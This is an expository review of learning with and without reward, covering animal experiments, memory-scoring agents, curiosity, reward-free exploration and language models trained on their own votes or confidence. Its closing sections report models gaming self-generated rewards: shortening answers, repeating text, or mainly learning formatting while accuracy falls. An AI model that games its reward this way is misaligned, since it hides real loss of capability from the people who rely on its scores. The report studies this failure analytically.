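Dopamine cells show a similar reversal in their response to salt in rats. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty solution normally lowered these cells' activity below its resting level. After salt depletion, the same solution produced larger peaks than the researchers had seen with sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this with a learner that computes its reward from how far its body is from a healthy balance. The reward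 for a drink then depends on the learner's state, so a value stored in one state can be wrong in another.

Robinson and Berridge describe their result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. If later rewards are left out, the formula adds the logarithm of κ, a factor for the body's present state, to a cue's learned value. With invented numbers, a learned value of −2 stays at −2 when κ is 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If κ rises to 55, its natural logarithm is about 4 and the cue's value becomes +2. This correction applied to the salt lever and not to the control lever, so the rats must also have stored which lever meant salt.

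### Why thirsty rats ignored the sugar water

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to understand how brain-like AI might be motivated, compares the salt result with an experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which some rats failed a seemingly easier test. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training began, strongly preferred the lever.

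So these rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, while Robinson and Berridge's rats needed no such experience with salt. Robinson and Berridge think this is because their rats had a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive. Their rats also didn't have to choose an action based on how good its outcome had been.

Byrnes offers another explanation. He thinks rules such as "salt is good when the body lacks it" are innate and belong to circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits have no access to most of what the rat knows about the world and receive only simple predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to reach the mouth. The predictions fade if the event is more than a few seconds away or something else intervenes. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew,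 whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the dispenser and open a flap.

Balleine's first study of the effect supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. Other rats, trained when full and tested when hungry, pressed slowly but opened the flap often. A smell of food from the flap might explain the difference, but a later, more systematic study again found that experience mattered more for actions further from the food.

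Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to buy more and felt no nausea until he saw the fruit at the stalls.

One experiment seems to count against Byrnes. Salt-deprived rats immediately pressed a lever in a cage where they had drunk salt water, even though they had to walk to get the drink. But Dickinson and a colleague later found that rats pressed just as much if the lever had delivered plain water and the salt water had come without a lever press. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt and that they pressed the lever out of excitement.

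He isn't certain that the salt experiment worked through innate circuits. The rats may have learned the rule from experience, if their ordinary feed was slightly salty and they were sometimes slightly short of salt. Experience may also explain why thirsty rats did prefer the lever immediately when the sugar water was very dilute. It may have tasted like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

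If Byrnes is correct, a rat can know what its action leads to, have an innate standard that would favour the outcome, and still fail to act on either. The robot immediately turned right only because its designer had connected its world model to its needs.

### Storing where actions lead

The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, is a compromise between a world model and a value function. For each situation, the learner stores how often it can expect to visit every other situation from there, counting later visits for less if it uses a discount factor. In symbols, M(*s*, *s*′) is the expected discounted number of visits to *s*′ after starting in *s*. The value of a situation is then

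V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s*′) R(*s*′)

where R(*s*′) is the reward for visiting *s*′, and the sum covers every situation.

If a robot turns left seven times in ten and there is no discounting, the junction has an entry of 0.7 for the food room and 0.3 for the water room. With the old rewards, these entries give the junction its earlier value of 8.8. When the food reward falls to 2, the robot can compute the new value, 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2, without another trip. To choose a turn, the robot can keep separate entries for left and right. Left leads to the food room and is now worth 2, while right leads to the water room and is worth 6, so the robot turns right at once.

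The robot can learn these entries with the temporal-difference rule by predicting visits to each place instead of reward, which the critic predicted. This requires no rewards, so the method suits agents that explore first and receive a task later.

But the entries depend on how the robot used to behave. Suppose the room on the left has two cupboards, one with food and one with batteries, and the robot has always gone to the food. Its entries for left are 1 for the food cupboard and 0 for the battery cupboard. If it now needs a battery, worth 20, it calculates 1 × 2 + 0 × 20 = 2 for left and turns right for water. A robot with a full world model would work out that it could go left and open the other cupboard. The successor representation also goes out of date if someone blocks a corridor, because it stores how often the robot ended up in each room and not the route it took.

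### Learning again from old events

Some systems store the events themselves in a replay memory. Each entry contains a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed, and the learner repeatedly trains on entries drawn from the memory. DeepMind's 2015 program for playing Atari games kept about a million recent frames, so it could learn from the same moment of play many times.

A replay memory can make it harder for a robot to adapt when its needs change. If the robot has recorded a hundred trips to the left with a reward of 10 and seven with a reward of 2, the average is about 9.5, and training on all of them will keep its estimate for left far too high. But if each entry also records that the robot found food, the robot can replace every old 10 with a 2. Replaying seven corrected entries then changes the estimate as much as seven new trips would, so the robot can learn to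 turn right without leaving its charger.

Many systems discard the details that would allow such a correction. In *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025), the learner buffers every situation, action and reward during an episode, but its long-term memory keeps only the best action found in each situation and the total discounted reward that followed (the return). The robot's entry for the junction would be "left, 10", omitting the food and what lay to the right.

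*Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) stores a return for every action tried and replaces it only with a higher one. This suits a game in which the learner can repeat any success. It would work badly for the robot, because a return of 2 would not replace a stored 10, and the entry for left would never fall however often food gave a lower return. A single lucky result would also never be corrected downward.

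### Scored memories in language-model agents

Many language-model agents keep written notes on earlier tasks, because retraining the model after each task would be expensive and could damage its other abilities. These systems usually choose notes by similarity. They convert the new task and every stored note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then give the model the notes whose numbers are closest to the task's. But a note on a similar task can contain bad advice.

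In *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each note contains a description of a task, an account of what the agent did, and a score for how useful the note has been. The system first discards notes that aren't similar enough to the new task. It then puts similarity and score on a common scale and ranks the remaining notes by (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × score. Suppose one note has a similarity of 0.9 and a score of 0.2, and another has 0.7 and 0.8. Similarity alone favours the first, but with λ at 0.5 the second ranks higher, with 0.75 against 0.55.

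After the task, the stored value of every note the model used moves part of the way towards the reward, just as the robot's estimate did. The model itself doesn't change. *Memento* (2025) uses a related design, in which the agent uses past rewards to learn which earlier cases to retrieve.

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the scoring to notes that helped indirectly. If the agent used note A when it wrote note B, and B later helps it succeed, MemRL credits only B. MemQ also gives some credit to A, and less to the notes used to write A. With typical settings, A receives 35% of B's correction and a note one step further back receives about 12%.

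The table shows average success rates in percent. In the first column, agents attempted the same tasks ten times, and in the other columns they used their collected notes on new tasks. MemP, the strongest competing method without learned scores, condenses past attempts into step-by-step procedures and has rules for revising them.

| Memory system | MemRL tests, repeated tasks | MemRL tests, new tasks | MemQ tests, new tasks |
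|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 70.9 | 48.5 |
| Similarity alone | 67.9 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| MemP | 73.6 | 76.6 | 53.7 |
| MemRL | 77.2 | 79.4 | 53.2 |
| MemQ | – | – | 56.2 |

MemRL, which scores its memories, beat the system that retrieves by similarity alone in every column. But MemRL also writes better notes than that system, so not all of its lead comes from the scores. MemP is a fairer comparison, and MemRL beat it by 3.6 points on repeated tasks and 2.8 on new ones. In Liao and colleagues' tests, however, MemRL did slightly worse than MemP on new tasks.

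Neither similarity nor usefulness is enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues compared five values of λ, equal weighting worked best. On a set of programming problems, Liao and colleagues' agent solved 42.9% when it ranked notes by similarity alone, 45.7% when it ranked them by score alone and 51.4% with a mixture. However, a separate, simpler system that retrieved notes by similarity solved 50.5% of the same problems, and the difference of about one point is well within the variation between runs. The case for scores is stronger on data-science tasks, where similarity retrieval did worse than no memory (41.1% against 44.0%) and MemQ reached 47.7%.

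MemQ also helped little with new multiple-choice questions. On a set of hard science questions, it scored 98.5% on those it had practised and 61.7% on new ones, less than a point ahead of MemRL. Its notes may have stored answers to particular questions more than methods for finding them.

The scores are informative. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the success rate rose from 21.5% with the lowest-scored notes to 88.1% with the highest. About 12% of the notes in the top group described failed attempts, which a system that kept only its successes would have lost. A failure can contain a useful warning, so evaluating whether an attempt succeeded is different from evaluating whether remembering it helps.

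### Computation, staleness and lost facts

A world model is flexible because the learner does its calculations at the moment of choice, but this can require a lot of computation. If the robot faced 20 junctions in a row with two turns at each, and no routes rejoined, it would have to compare 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, routes. With a value function, it would compare two numbers at each junction. The successor representation also avoids the search but needs more storage. For a building with a thousand places, it has up to a million entries, whereas a value function has a thousand.

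World models go out of date too. If someone swaps the food and the water, a robot looking for water will turn right, where the water used to be, and find food. It learns from that one trip what is now on the right, and if it knows that only one room can hold food, it can correct the rest of its map. A robot that learns values with a small learning rate needs several trips because each unexpected result changes its values only slightly, in case the result was a fluke.

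With a larger learning rate, stored values would adapt faster but be less reliable. Zhang and colleagues show that, when the kinds of tasks and rewards stay the same, the variance of a stored value eventually stays below α/(2 − α) times the variance of the rewards, where α is the learning rate. This limit is a nineteenth of the reward variance at a rate of 0.1 and a third at 0.5, but at 0.5 the robot would turn right after only two disappointing trips instead of seven. No single rate is best both for a stable world with noisy rewards and for one that changes suddenly.

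A falling score also doesn't show what went wrong. In MemRL, the scores of all the notes the model uses together move towards the same reward, so a good note can lose points because it appeared beside a bad one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this credit assignment problem. The score could also have fallen because the agent's tasks had changed. The note's text may help someone work out the cause, and the system can always score the note again.

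That is no longer possible once a system uses scores to decide what to delete. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rates each memory by features including its age, whether the attempt succeeded, how often the agent has used it and how much it has helped since. Deleting memories by score keeps the store small and removes clutter. But if the agent's tasks change, it can't recover deleted memories that would have become useful.

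## Artificial learners trained without reward

A robot that has not yet received a task has no reward scores, but it can still learn which doors lead where. Much of modern AI depends on this kind of learning. According to *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), the conventional wisdom is that developers should train a large system mainly by self-supervised learning, in which it predicts one part of the data from another, and use rewards only to fine-tune it. The phrase "without reward" can be misleading, because some of these learners compute their own rewards and others receive one as soon as training ends.

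### Predicting text

Pretraining adjusts all of a language model's weights to predict the next token in text, and the text itself supplies the correct token. Storing the fact that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya lowers the loss on any sentence that mentions it, and learning some French lowers the loss on French novels. After training on enough text, the model can answer questions and translate, although nobody rewarded it for either.

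A language model's pretraining loss doesn't measure whether the text is good or bad. If the training data contain a sound proof and a flawed one, the model learns to continue both. People judge quality when they choose the training text, and again after pretraining, when they write a prompt or fine-tune the model on answers they approve of.

After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model's predictions can still change in response to what it reads. If a prompt defines five invented words, the model can use them correctly in its reply. This counts as learning under the definition used so far, although it changes only the model's temporary internal activity, which disappears when the conversation ends.

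Training on next-word prediction can produce a model that learns from its prompt, even if nobody aimed for this. Suppose the training text includes daily logs from many buildings. In half of them, food is on the left nine days in ten, and in the other half it is on the right nine days in ten. At the start of a new log, the best estimate of the probability that food is on the left is 0.5. If it was there on the first day, the best estimate for the second day is 0.82, and after two such days it is 0.89. A model that always gave the same probability would have a higher loss, so gradient descent favours weights that use the earlier lines. The finished model can adapt to an unfamiliar building within one prompt.

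A prompt can also contain rewards, such as "left, 10 points; right, 6 points". These don't train the model, because no learning rule uses them to change its weights. They are information that helps the model answer a question about how to get the most points, but not one about where the water is. The evaluation comes from the request, and the model can't always provide it alone. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which prompting models to criticize and revise their own answers often failed without outside feedback.

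### Curiosity as a reward

Unlike a language model, which is given its text, a robot has to gather its own experience. A curiosity reward encourages it to seek out observations it can't yet predict. In the usual design, one network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the size of its error becomes the reward for the policy. The predictor learns to reduce this error, while the policy learns to choose actions that lead to large errors.

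In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game scores only to measure the results. They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because it can reveal the game's aim. For example, in Breakout, where the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every moment of survival is enough to produce a high score.

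The curious agents that used one way of representing the screen scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Another curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that following curiosity often raises the score because game designers lead players to new things. In some games, though, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

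The best-known failure of curiosity is the noisy-television problem. Suppose the robot finds a screen that shows one of two pictures at random. Even a perfect predictor gets 1 bit of surprise from each look, while a corridor the robot has learned gives none, so a policy rewarded for surprise keeps the robot at the screen. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last. Agents with only that reward never found it, while agents also rewarded for surprise usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, the curious agents learned much more slowly, although some runs eventually succeeded.

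*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the noise problem and a remedy to work that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. His original rule rewarded a learner for prediction errors, and his second rewarded it when those errors fell over time. Noise stays unpredictable, so under the second rule the learner soon stops earning reward from it.

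*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rules on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells are predictable, and the other half show 200 new random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the predictable half was 7.11 with the original rule and 2.94 with the second rule. Even a perfect predictor would have an average error of about 7.07 on the random half, so an agent following the original rule did about as badly on the predictable cells as if they had been random.

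Hou, An and Du (*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, 2025) measure progress with a second network, which estimates what the predictor's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this estimate minus the logarithm of the present error. If the error falls from 4 to 2, the reward is about 0.69, while an error that stays at 4 gives a reward of 0. They prove that, for a simple model of noise, the reward is zero exactly when the predictor has learned nothing. Their agent explored more of a 3D maze than agents with earlier curiosity rewards did, but Hou, An and Du still describe exploration amid such noise as an open problem.

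Agents trained with a curiosity reward do learn from evaluation, because the reward marks observations as worth seeking. But only the policy needs the reward, since the predictor would learn from the same observations in the same way if the agent had come across them by accident.

### Exploring before the task is known

Curiosity does not guarantee what an agent will know when it stops exploring. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) look for such a guarantee. Their agent first explores without a task. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must find a good policy using only the data it has stored.

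In an environment with *S* situations, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, the number of episodes their method needs grows roughly as

*S*² × *A* × *H*⁵ / ε²

where ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. With high probability, the same data then suffice for any number of reward functions. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs a number of episodes that grows with *S*, not *S*². In a building with 100 rooms, preparing for every possible task therefore takes something like 100 times as much exploration as preparing for one. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this extra factor. Later algorithms reduce the dependence on *H*, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, but not the dependence on *S*².

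To explore, the method takes each room in turn and gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching it at a certain step and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has learned its routes, it follows them at random and builds a world model by counting where each action leads. It can neglect a room it would reach only once in a million attempts, because such a room hardly affects the average reward. The agent does learn from rewards while exploring, but they are temporary and cover every room it can reasonably reach, whatever its later task.

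This guarantee covers only environments small enough that every situation can be listed. For larger ones, researchers describe each situation by its features and make assumptions about how the features relate to the environment. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a limit that depends on the number of features instead of the number of situations. It also cites a proof that, under a weaker assumption, the number of episodes grows exponentially with *H*.

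### Agents that receive their task after training

The successor representation lets a robot revalue the places it usually visits, but its entries depend on its old habits. Forward-backward learning, a more recent method, avoids this by training a whole family of policies. Each policy has its own task vector *z*, a list of numbers that stands for a reward. The learner also gives every place *s* a list of numbers, B(*s*), and learns a third list, F, that summarizes where an action leads under each policy. When someone finally supplies a reward *r*, the agent computes

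*z* = average of *r*(*s*) × B(*s*)

over places it has stored, and follows the policy for that *z*. To aim for a single place, it uses that place's B as its *z*. Its weights don't change at this point.

The lists have to be short to be useful, which limits the tasks they can express. Suppose the room on the left has a food cupboard and a battery cupboard, but B has only one number for each room. A reward for batteries then becomes a reward for the whole left-hand room, and the robot has no basis for choosing between the cupboards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states that, in general, the method guarantees the best policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of its features.

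*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) used this approach to control a simulated humanoid. Later that year, Li, Luo and colleagues used it in *BFM-Zero* to control a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained the system in simulation, with 40 recordings of human movement as examples, and transferred it to the robot without further training. An operator could then give the robot a pose, a motion to follow or a reward for an action such as raising its arms. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. When someone pulled it to the floor while it was holding a pose, it got up again.

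The tests on the real robot were mostly demonstrations rather than measurements. In simulation, the version for the real robot scored about 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealized version with full information and fixed physics. When Li and colleagues attached 4 kg to the robot's torso, it lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. They then searched in simulation for a better *z*, using a score for keeping the other foot raised. With the new *z*, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

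The training used no task rewards, but it did evaluate behavior in other ways. The procedure set random values of *z* as practice tasks and rewarded each policy for pursuing its own task. It also penalized unsafe movements, such as pushing a joint to its limit, and used a second network to score how human the movements looked.

Researchers are still improving these methods. *TD-JEPA* (2025) learns from stored data without rewards and matches or exceeds earlier methods on 13 datasets. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) analyses when the lists that forward-backward learning is meant to find can exist. It also introduces a simpler method, which performed 24% better on average across ten kinds of control task. *ABI* (2026) leaves out the family of policies and uses a representation learned without rewards to choose among actions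 from existing policies.

Wang and colleagues train agents to reach goals using a critic that learns to classify whether a possible goal came later in the same run as an action or from another run. The runs provide the correct answers. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic associates with the commanded goal. Increasing the networks from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time agents spent near their goals by 2 to 5 in robot-arm tasks and by more than 50 in humanoid tasks. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself at the target; with 16, it walked there; and with 256, it learned to vault a wall. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that other goal-reaching methods had not benefited consistently from greater depth, and proposes one intended to do so.

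No person scores these runs, but reaching the goal counts as success. Wang and colleagues define the reward as the probability of reaching the goal at the next step.

### Planning towards a picture

A goal can also be a photograph of the desired result. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The network predicted an abstract description of the hidden parts of each clip, so it didn't have to reproduce details such as the position of every leaf. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict how the description of a scene changes when a robot arm moves. The second stage used less than 62 hours of video, including failed attempts, with no labels for the task or whether it succeeded.

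An experimenter gives the arm's control system a picture of the goal. For each of 800 possible movements, the system predicts a description of the result and measures its distance from the description of the picture. It then samples new movements close to the best ones and repeats the comparison. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement and the system starts planning the next one. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds. The distance plays the same role as a reward when the system chooses a movement, but it is never used to change the system's weights.

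Assran and colleagues tested the arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of 20 trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. However, the arm succeeded in only 25% of trials where it just had to grasp the box, even though picking up and placing the box also requires grasping it.

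For picking and placing, the experimenters supplied two intermediate pictures in addition to the final one and fixed the number of steps to spend on each, which divided the task into parts. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. People also influenced the video training by filtering the largest collection to resemble established datasets. In a separate comparison, this filtering raised average accuracy on visual tests by 1.4 points.

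### Learning from the results of untried actions

Many tasks for language-model agents have no usable reward. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. Developers therefore often train agents to imitate experts, but an agent trained this way never observes the results of other actions. To supply this experience, Zhang and colleagues have the agent try other actions at each step of an expert's demonstration and record what follows, a method they call early experience. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, they took 21,031 expert steps and added eight alternatives to each, which gave 189,279 examples.

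They use these examples in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict the result of each action, as it would any other text. It might learn, for example, that entering an invalid date produces an error message. The developers then train the same weights to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model reads the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. In an online shop, it might note that a red shirt costs $30, which is over the $20 budget. The developers then train it to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

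The table gives results for one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where they measure how closely answers match the correct ones.

| Benchmark | Prompt only | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
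| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (research questions) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation on every benchmark with all three models tested, by 0.6 to 18.4 points, without extra training steps. Seeing the results of alternative actions seems to matter, since the model's success on WebShop fell to 25.0%, well below imitation, when it wrote explanations without seeing them. When trained only to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, the model reached 53.1% before training became unstable.

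Early experience reduces the need for demonstrations but doesn't remove it. On WebShop, both methods did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. On ALFWorld, they needed half. Many of the demonstrations had already passed an evaluation. For Tau-Bench, Zhang and colleagues had a strong model attempt each training task four times and kept only the attempts that earned the full reward. For SearchQA, they kept only the attempts that ended in the right answer.

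Self-reflection depends on the expert in another way, because the model is told which action was the expert's and has to justify it. Some of the alternative actions would also have worked, which may be why adding more of them eventually stopped helping. The first stage of world modelling requires no comparison with the expert's action, although what the model predicts can still include evaluation. In one WebShop example, the description of the page after a purchase mentions a reward score but not its value.

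Rewards were still useful after reward-free training. Training with GRPO raised success on WebShop from 58.6% to 91.4% for the model that had learned by world modelling, and from 47.3% to 80.5% for the one that had only imitated. The same model with neither kind of preparation rose from zero to 0.8%, because it had hardly any successes for the rewards to reinforce.

### Knowledge, exploration and choice

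None of these learners needed a task reward to acquire knowledge. They corrected their predictions directly against the next token, the hidden part of a video or the result of an action. Rewards did help the exploring agents reach the experience they learned from. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent wandering at random can take exponentially long to reach a distant part of its environment.

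The systems needed some standard to choose actions for a purpose. The humanoid had no task until it was given a reward, a pose or a motion, and the robot arm needed a picture. These standards could be supplied after training, like the preference given to the robot that had already mapped two rooms.

A language model that only continues text does not need reward to acquire knowledge or make choices. It can reproduce the decisions of writers who had preferences, even though nobody has scored the model's own decisions. The agents that learned from early experience also took their choices from someone else, and in several of the benchmarks a test had already separated the good choices from the bad.

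## Language models that grade their own answers

A verifier that rewards a language model for correct mathematics answers needs a reference answer for every problem, which a person or program has to supply. To avoid this, researchers have tried computing the reward from the model's own answers. This has raised scores on mathematics tests considerably, at least for a while, even though the reward uses no information from outside the model.

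### Agreement and confidence

One family of self-generated rewards uses agreement between attempts. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, have a model answer a question 64 times and treat the most common answer as correct. Each attempt then receives

*r* = 1 if its answer matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

and GRPO turns these marks into advantages as usual. Zuo and colleagues trained models directly on test questions, but withheld the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it slipped from 29.1% to 27.7%.

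The other family uses the model's confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) proposes self-certainty as the only reward, on the grounds that models are often less confident about unfamiliar tasks. For an answer of *T* tokens, the reward is

*r* = (1/*T*) Σₜ D(U ‖ *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token *t*, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0 for that position. If it gives one token a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it scores 0.43. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it scores 2.08. Related methods reward low entropy (the model's average uncertainty about the next token) or a high probability for the tokens the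 model wrote.

### What a vote among three attempts does

To see the effect of voting, suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability *p*. The model makes three attempts and learns by plain REINFORCE. Rewarding an answer of A raises A's score relative to B's by 1 − *p*, and rewarding an answer of B lowers it by *p*.

An attempt at A wins the vote unless both of the other attempts give B, so its chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − *p*)². An attempt at B wins unless both of the others give A, so its chance is 1 − *p*². The average push on A's score is therefore

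*p*(1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *p*)*p*[1 − *p*²] = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives the same formula and shows that GRPO only multiplies it by √2. At *p* = 0.7, the vote pushes the model towards A by an average of 0.084, whether A is right or wrong. If A were wrong, a verifier with the true answer would push the model towards B by an average of 0.21. The vote has no effect on average when the model is evenly divided, and little effect when it is almost certain. The push is strongest when the model gives one answer about 79% of the time.

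The majority of three votes can also differ from the answer the model gives most often. At *p* = 0.7, the less common answer, B, wins 21.6% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these sampling errors from cases in which the model's most common answer is itself wrong. Taking more attempts makes sampling errors rarer, but when the most common answer is wrong, it also makes that answer more likely to win.

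This process is called sharpening, because repeated updates strengthen the model's existing preference. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that voting eventually makes the model give its initial majority answer every time, provided that the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards. They also used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. On the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

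Sharpening can still raise a test score. Suppose a test has ten questions, each with two possible answers, and a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven questions and 40% of the time on the other three. Its average accuracy is 54%. If it always gave its most frequent answer to each question, it would score 70%. A majority vote over the model's answers would have scored the same before any training, and a model that only sharpened its answers to each question separately could never do better.

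### Improvement beyond the original vote

A model trained on its own majority vote sometimes becomes more accurate than that vote. On one set of competition problems, Zuo and colleagues raised a small model's average accuracy to more than 20 points above its majority-vote score before training. Part of their explanation is that a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 42, and eight attempts give 17 twice and six other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 17, but the other six attempts correctly receive 0. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was initially right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

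That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model got only about 13% of these problems right. A reward of 0 for every attempt would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example with eight attempts, training reinforces only the two whose answer was 17.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Each update combines many problems, which all change the same weights. In their measurements, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch. Wrong votes tend to be wrong in unrelated ways, so their effects largely cancel. Correct votes push the weights in a common direction, presumably because the same sound methods solve many problems.

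In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. Before training, the model's majority answer was also wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 updates, it was right on 13 of these, although the model had never trained on them.

Errors in the rewards don't cancel out when they follow a common pattern. Wilson and colleagues took rewards based on true answers and reversed about a fifth of them, specifically those for the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. The resulting update had a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the correct update, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Reversing the same number of rewards at random did not change the update's direction.

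Even with ordinary votes, training on true answers worked better in the end. Over 20 updates, the accuracy of the model's majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting rewards and to 84.5% with true answers.

### Early gains and later collapse

A more serious problem is that models that grade their own answers can get worse with longer training. He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with voting and once with true answers. Voting did as well or better at first, but then the model's accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They tried five self-generated rewards with many training settings, and nearly all of the runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

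The rewards failed in different ways. One method rewards the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Methods that reward low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Voting and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

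Some of the early gains also overstate how much the models improve at solving problems. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three confidence rewards and found that the models usually stopped improving after about 20 updates. Over those 20 updates, the number of MATH-500 answers that one model got right and put in the required format rose from 260 to 288. But the number it got right regardless of format went from 291 to 289, so it had mainly learned to use the required format.

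After 40 updates the number of right answers had dropped, to 235 according to the paper's text or 261 according to its breakdown. The model also used words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, less frequently. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little from these rewards, as one would expect if much of the benefit is in formatting.

Voting is difficult to use for computer code because two correct programs can look very different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested four confidence rewards on a small model and compared them with a reward for passing software tests. With the best confidence reward, the model scored 16.6% on a set of programming problems after 30 updates, compared with 15.4% after 100 updates with the test-based reward. But by update 100, the answers of models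 trained with confidence rewards had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to under 1,100, while those of the model trained with the test-based reward were still about 5,300 tokens long. With self-certainty as the reward, the score had fallen to 9.3% by update 200.

The models had become more confident about both right and wrong programs, so their confidence was a worse guide to which programs worked. Switching to real tests early avoided the damage. A model that switched after 50 updates of self-certainty reached 15.1%, about the same as one that had used real tests from the start, while one that switched after 105 updates reached only 12.0%.

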